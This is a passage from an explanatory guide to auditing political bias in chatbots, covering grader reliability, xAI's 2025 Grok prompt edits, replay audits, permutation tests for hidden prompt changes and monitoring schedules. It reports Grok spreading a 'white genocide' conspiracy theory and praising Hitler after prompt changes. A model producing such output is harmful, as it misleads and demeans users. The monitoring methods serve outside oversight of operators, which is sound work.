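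The graders' average also correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers. Auditors should therefore have people rate a sample from both runs and compare the human estimate of the operator effect with the graders'. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, adds two useful checks. It regraded all the answers with a model from a different company, and it hid country names in some answers to see whether the scores changed, which had only a minor effect. An auditor testing answers about US politics could hide party and politician names in the same way, although the grader may still recognise a party from its policies.

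### Answers missing from the average

Researchers often leave out answers they can't score, and the remaining ones may not be typical. Faulborn and colleagues dropped about 33% of their answers because their classifier was less than 90% confident about them. This made the remaining labels more accurate, but answers that argue both sides are probably harder to classify than one-sided ones. If an operator's instructions make a chatbot more balanced, such a filter could remove many of the balanced answers and understate the instructions' effect.

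The auditor can calculate how much the missing scores could change the operator effect. Suppose the reference run is complete and averages −30. Under the operator's prompt, 10% of the scores are missing and the rest average −20. If every missing answer were as far left as possible, at −100, the true average would be 0.9 × (−20) − 10 = −28. If they were all at +100, it would be −8. The operator effect is therefore between 2 and 22 points to the right. With a third of the scores missing, it could be from about 17 points to the left to 50 to the right. These are extreme cases, but the auditor can use them to tell when she needs people to score the missing answers to be sure of even the effect's direction.

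Refusals need different treatment because they have no hidden slant score to recover. In Convovo's study, GPT refused in 313 of 1,437 answers and Grok in 375, and the headline percentages exclude these refusals. GPT chose a Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, but in 75% of all its answers. Grok chose a Republican in 92% and 66%, respectively. The higher percentages show which side each model favoured when it chose one, and the lower ones show how often someone who asked would get a recommendation for that side.

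An operator can change either figure without changing the other much. If the operator's instructions made GPT refuse twice as often, but equally often for Democrats and Republicans, the 97% would stay the same while the 75% fell. Dropping neutral answers hides a similar change, and the models tested by Bućan and colleagues differed widely in how often they answered neutrally. So the auditor should count neutral answers as zeros in the average, and publish how many answers in each run were left-leaning, right-leaning, neutral, refused or unscored.

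## Auditing changes in a deployed chatbot's instructions

An operator can rewrite its chatbot's instructions the day after an audit, so an auditor who wants to track the chatbot over time has to measure it repeatedly. If the operator publishes its system prompts, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same model and compare the answers. If the operator keeps them secret, the auditor has to detect changes from the chatbot's answers alone.

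### How Grok's prompt changed in 2025

Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, according to the xAI statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users on X asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog.

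In a similar incident in February, Grok's visible reasoning showed users an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee for that change. After the May incident, xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where programmers share code and the history of its changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that the company promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team.

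Outsiders could therefore read xAI's next political edit. On July 6 or 7 (accounts differ), the company told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. The May prompt was milder. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media.

Late on July 7, xAI made another change, accidentally restoring old instructions that did not appear in the published prompts. Engadget reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 10, Willison guessed from the published prompts that the new lines about the media and political incorrectness were responsible. Two days later, xAI instead blamed the restored instructions, including a line about not being afraid to offend, which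 had never been in its public archive.

xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on July 9. On July 11, xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media. On July 15 it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, around the time it told Grok 4 not to adopt Musk's views.

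News reports differ on what Grok 4's prompt contained that week. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the "politically incorrect" line from it, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says xAI seemed to have removed the line. xAI had several prompts for different versions of Grok. The reporters may have read different prompts, or the same one on different days.

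### Replaying old prompts

A *replay audit* runs a product's past system prompts on one fixed model to see how each prompt changes the model's answers. The New York Times did this with Grok's old prompts through xAI's API, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to New England Public Media (2025), the Times examined thousands of answers.

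By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. In an example from The Decoder that fits this pattern, Grok said on July 8 that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by July 11 it said there were two. An auditor who compared only the May and July 15 prompts would have missed the move to the left.

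Opposite shifts like these largely cancel in an average. If 21 answers moved 20 points to the right, 14 moved 20 points to the left and 6 stayed the same, the average shift would be only 3.4 points to the right. The counts alone would be weak evidence of a general push to the right. If each of the 35 answers that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 30% of the time. The division by topic is more informative because it suggests the prompts affected economic and social questions differently.

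It is unclear why the social answers moved left under prompts that seem designed to do the opposite. An instruction to think independently may give more weight to the underlying model's lean. If that lean is further left on social issues than on economic ones, the instruction could move the social and economic answers apart. Testing the independence instruction on its own would show whether it has this effect.

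Because the business version of Grok gave the Times more neutral answers, The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. If both versions used the same model, the comparison is evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. It is weaker evidence of what xAI intended, especially since some of the edits moved answers left.

#### What a replay can establish

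Replaying different prompts on the same model with the same settings isolates the effect of the prompt text. If the May prompt scores −12 and the July prompt scores +4, the 16-point difference comes from the prompts. The auditor can measure this months later, even if nobody tested the chatbot at the time.

An auditor who replays the prompts on Grok 4 can't be sure that users saw the same shift. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 in the middle of the July edits, and the same prompt can move two models by different amounts. If the July prompt would have moved Grok 3 by only 5 points, a replay on Grok 4 would give the wrong figure for the first days of July. Running the prompts on both models would solve this, but only while the company still offers Grok 3.

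The replay also leaves out anything the operator didn't publish. An auditor who replayed the public prompt for July 8 would have tested the wrong instructions. Even with the right instructions, 41 survey questions might not have reproduced the offensive posts, because two of the lines xAI blamed concerned how Grok replied to other people's posts. The auditor would have needed to give Grok hostile posts to reply to.

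The auditor also cannot recreate the news as it was when the old prompt was in use. The Times asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and a model with web access could answer differently in September than in May because of events in between. She can turn off search, but the replay then excludes any effect the old prompt had on which sources the model chose.

### Which companies publish their prompts

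Of the eight companies reviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

Anthropic was still publishing its system prompts in September 2026. Each model has a page with dated versions of its prompt, but the archive covers only the Claude website and mobile apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the archive omits the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products that carry out tasks for users. It also omits blocks of text that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. When Willison asked Claude about one such block, Claude listed others on memory, web search and citations. A model's description of its own prompt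 may be wrong, but these features can affect political answers, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the published text is complete.

xAI appears to have stopped updating its archive. In November 2025 the archive included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as text that xAI adds to requests sent through its API. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks GitHub projects, showed that the last change was six months old. A month earlier, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published its chat prompts.

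The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so outside auditors do not get an archive of prompts. Because a company that only deploys somebody else's model is not the developer, its prompt could remain secret.

Publishing the prompt doesn't reveal every change in a chatbot's behavior. Grok had named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation on X. In tests in April 2025 it no longer did, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. An auditor who monitored only the published prompt would have had no reason to run a test.

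### Detecting a change in a hidden prompt

If the prompt is secret, the auditor can collect answers at two different times and test whether they differ by more than chance. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, do this with a method that Levin and colleagues had developed to detect unauthorised use of a company's system prompt. It works as follows:

1. Ask each of n questions k times at the start and k times later, which gives two batches of n × k answers.
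2. Use a language model to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings in each batch to get two mean vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and calculate their *cosine similarity*: s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|). This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ.
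4. For each question, mix its 2k answers together and randomly deal k of them to each batch. Then recalculate the similarity.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower.

As in the random-label test for phrase counts, the shuffles show how large a difference chance alone would produce. Suppose the two real batches have a similarity of 0.91, and 12 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.91 or less. The p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor concludes that something has changed.

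She shuffles answers within each question because answers about abortion differ from answers about taxes regardless of the prompt. If she shuffled across questions, some shuffles would put most of the abortion answers in one batch. The similarity would then often be low by chance, which could hide a real change.

The test needs enough answers to detect a change. Suppose there is one question with two answers per batch. Both early answers have the embedding (1, 0) and both later ones have (0, 1), so the change is clear. There are six ways to deal four answers into two labelled batches of two. Two of them keep the early and later answers apart, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. With four answers per batch, there are 70 ways, and the p-value falls to 2/70, or about 3%. More questions also help, because each one multiplies the number of possible shuffles.

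#### How well it worked

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by collecting one batch of answers under a neutral system prompt and another under a biased one. In about a quarter or more of the trials, they left the prompt unchanged to count false alarms. One set of biased prompts gave the model a religious identity. Another made it a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The test questions for that set covered general politics and did not mention the conspiracies.

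| Model | Correct results, religious prompts | Correct results, conspiracy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 98% |

Across these six experiments, the test gave false alarms in 5 of the 183 trials without a change (2.7%), which is consistent with a 5% threshold.

Those prompts were only a few sentences long, so Kröger and Barkett also used Grok 4's much longer published prompt, which they rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected the change in all 37 trials and gave no false alarms in the 13 trials without a change. But all 37 trials used the same rewritten prompt, so they show only that the test reliably detects that one change. Thirteen trials are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 5% would give no false alarms in 13 trials about half the time.

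The method's sensitivity is also a weakness. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference, so a positive result does not mean that the chatbot's politics have changed. The test also can't distinguish a move from left to right from the reverse, because swapping the two batches gives the same similarity. The auditor still has to score the answers for slant, but she can use the permutation test as an easy way to decide when to do so.

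### Separating a new prompt from a new model

Operators often change the model and the instructions together. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also added a line to the system prompt that allowed Claude to decline to give a one-word answer about a contested issue. Someone who compared Claude's political answers before and after the release would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

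An auditor can separate them by asking the product and the bare model the same questions before and after. Economists did this with the stations that Sinclair bought, using local rivals as the comparison. Suppose the product moves from −20 to +5, while the model without the operator's instructions moves from −25 to −18. The difference in differences is

(5 − (−20)) − (−18 − (−25)) = 25 − 7 = 18

The instructions account for 18 of the 25 points and the new model for the other 7. The auditor does not need to know the instructions, because she only compares answers.

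The calculation assumes that the old instructions would have had the same effect on the new model as on the old one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | −25 | −18 |
| Old instructions | −20 | Not measured |
| New instructions | Not measured | +5 |

On the old model, the old instructions added 5 points. If they would have done the same on the new model, the missing score in the middle row is −13, and the new instructions moved it 18 points, to +5. But models can respond differently to the same text. If the old instructions would instead have brought the new model to −3, the edit accounts for only 8 points and the change of model for 17.

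If the old prompt is public, the auditor can fill in that cell by running the new model with it. If the result is close to −13, the assumption holds. If the prompt is secret, she can check whether the gap between the product and the bare model stayed the same across past model updates when the operator seems not to have changed its instructions.

She also assumes that the API provides the same model as the product, that both switched to the new version at the same time, and that nothing else in the product changed. If the operator added a search tool that week, the 18 points would include its effect. Hidden instructions in the API cancel out only if they stay the same throughout.

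The estimate is less precise than a single score because it combines four scores. If each has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the estimate is √(4 × 3²) = 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 18 runs from about 6 to 30. Using the same questions each time usually narrows the interval.

### False alarms from repeated tests

An auditor who tests 20 topics every day at the 5% threshold should expect an average of one false alarm a day, the same number as from testing the 20 lines of a prompt each day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem but simulated only a single check for each change.

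Because real changes are rare, most alarms may be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose an operator edits its prompt once every 50 days, and an auditor runs a daily test that catches 98% of edits and gives a false alarm on 5% of days without one. Over 50 days she can expect 0.98 true alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so about 71% of her alarms would be false.

She could make the threshold stricter by dividing 5% by 20, which gives 0.25% for each topic. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5% a day, but that still means about 18 days with a false alarm in a year. To keep the chance at 5% for a month of daily tests, she would need a threshold of 0.05 / 600, or about 0.008%. A thousand shuffles are too few to measure a p-value that small, and at that threshold the test would miss many modest changes.

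Repeating the test with new answers after each alarm is often better. Two independent false alarms in a row on the same topic have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so across 20 topics she would confirm a false alarm about once every 20 days. However, the two tests are not independent if they use the same early batch, because unusual answers in that batch would make every later batch look different from it. She can avoid this by collecting two batches at the start and saving the second for confirmation.

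### Near-daily sampling during the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger monitoring project. The researchers, from Stanford and MIT, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They produced most of the questions by combining 573 basic questions with 21 variations, such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

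The study separates questions whose answers should change with the news, such as who will win, from those whose answers should not, such as how the election process works. It also includes mathematics and medical questions as controls. If answers to all these types of question change on the same day, the developer has probably updated the whole model. If only the answers about candidates change, the cause is more likely to be the news or a targeted edit.

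This reasoning doesn't always work. Around September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted only on questions about current events. The model had no internet access, so the news could not have caused the shift. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause.

Researchers traced a sudden change in GPT-4o's answers on October 2 to a change in the model version. They had requested the model by its general name, which OpenAI had switched from a May version to an August one. Requesting a dated version prevents this in the reference runs, but the product itself may still switch versions, so an auditor also needs to track which one the product uses.

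Another sudden change, on September 3, affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini. Competing companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day, so an auditor who saw this should check her own testing setup. The study switched to a different Perplexity model on that date, so the researchers may have edited their software then, though they do not give this as the cause. A difference-in-differences comparison would cancel out such a shift if it affected the product and the bare model equally.

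The answers also varied from day to day when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which should remove most randomness. An auditor therefore can't treat one changed answer as evidence of an edit.

To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off answers after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Some models with web access used up this space summarising the question, which made their answers look alike and may have hidden real changes. The project also tested models through APIs rather than the chatbots most people use, because the chatbots limited the number of questions and the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing later answers. An auditor tracking one chatbot with a few dozen questions can more easily test it directly.

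### A schedule and a record

The July 2025 update that revived Grok's old instructions lasted 16 hours. An auditor who tested Grok once a week, at a random time, would have had about a 10% chance of testing it during those hours. If she had tested it once a day, her chance would have been 67%, and if she had tested it every 12 hours, she would have been certain to sample the update. Frequent small samples are therefore better than occasional large ones for detecting brief changes.

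Suppose she chooses 20 political topics with two questions on each, and adds ten non-political control questions. The following schedule would be practical for one product:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before monitoring starts | Collect two separate batches of answers from the product |
| Every 12 hours | Save any published prompt and ask the product all 50 questions twice |
| Every day | Run one permutation test on all the political answers together, with a 1% threshold |
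| Every week | Test each topic separately, with a 0.25% threshold, and score the slant of the product and the bare model |
| After an alarm | Collect new answers, compare them with the second starting batch, and score the direction of any change |
| After a confirmed change | Calculate the difference in differences, and replay the old and new prompts if they are available |
| When a new model appears | Run the old and new prompts on both models before the company withdraws the old one |
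| Every three months | Have people from both parties rate a sample of answers |

This requires 200 answers a day from the product. The daily test would give between three and four false alarms a year and the weekly tests two or three, so she would have to investigate about six. The daily test could miss an edit that affects only one topic, because the other answers would dilute it, but the weekly tests are designed to catch this. Some edits are too gradual for either test to detect at first. She should keep comparing new answers with both the original batches and the previous week's, so that small shifts in the same direction add up.

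She should also run the full comparison whenever a published prompt changes, even if the new lines aren't about politics. The Claude Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, includes an instruction to keep answers brief, and in the LessWrong replication a word limit made GPT-5.5 and Claude give more left-only answers.

Willison's archive of Anthropic's prompts is a good model for the record. A program checks the published pages once a day, saves each version with its date and highlights the differences. It uses an OpenAI model to summarise the changes, because Willison does not trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. A political audit also needs to record:

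- the source of each prompt, and the exact times at which the auditor first and last saw it
- the product, subscription, account settings and model version
- every question and complete answer, with any searches the chatbot made
- the grading model's version and instructions
- every test, including those that found nothing, and the thresholds she chose in advance

The chatbot's complete answers matter most because the auditor can't collect them again after the operator changes the product. If she later replaces her grading model, she can rescore the old answers with the new one. Without rescoring, a change of grader could look like a change in the chatbot's politics.
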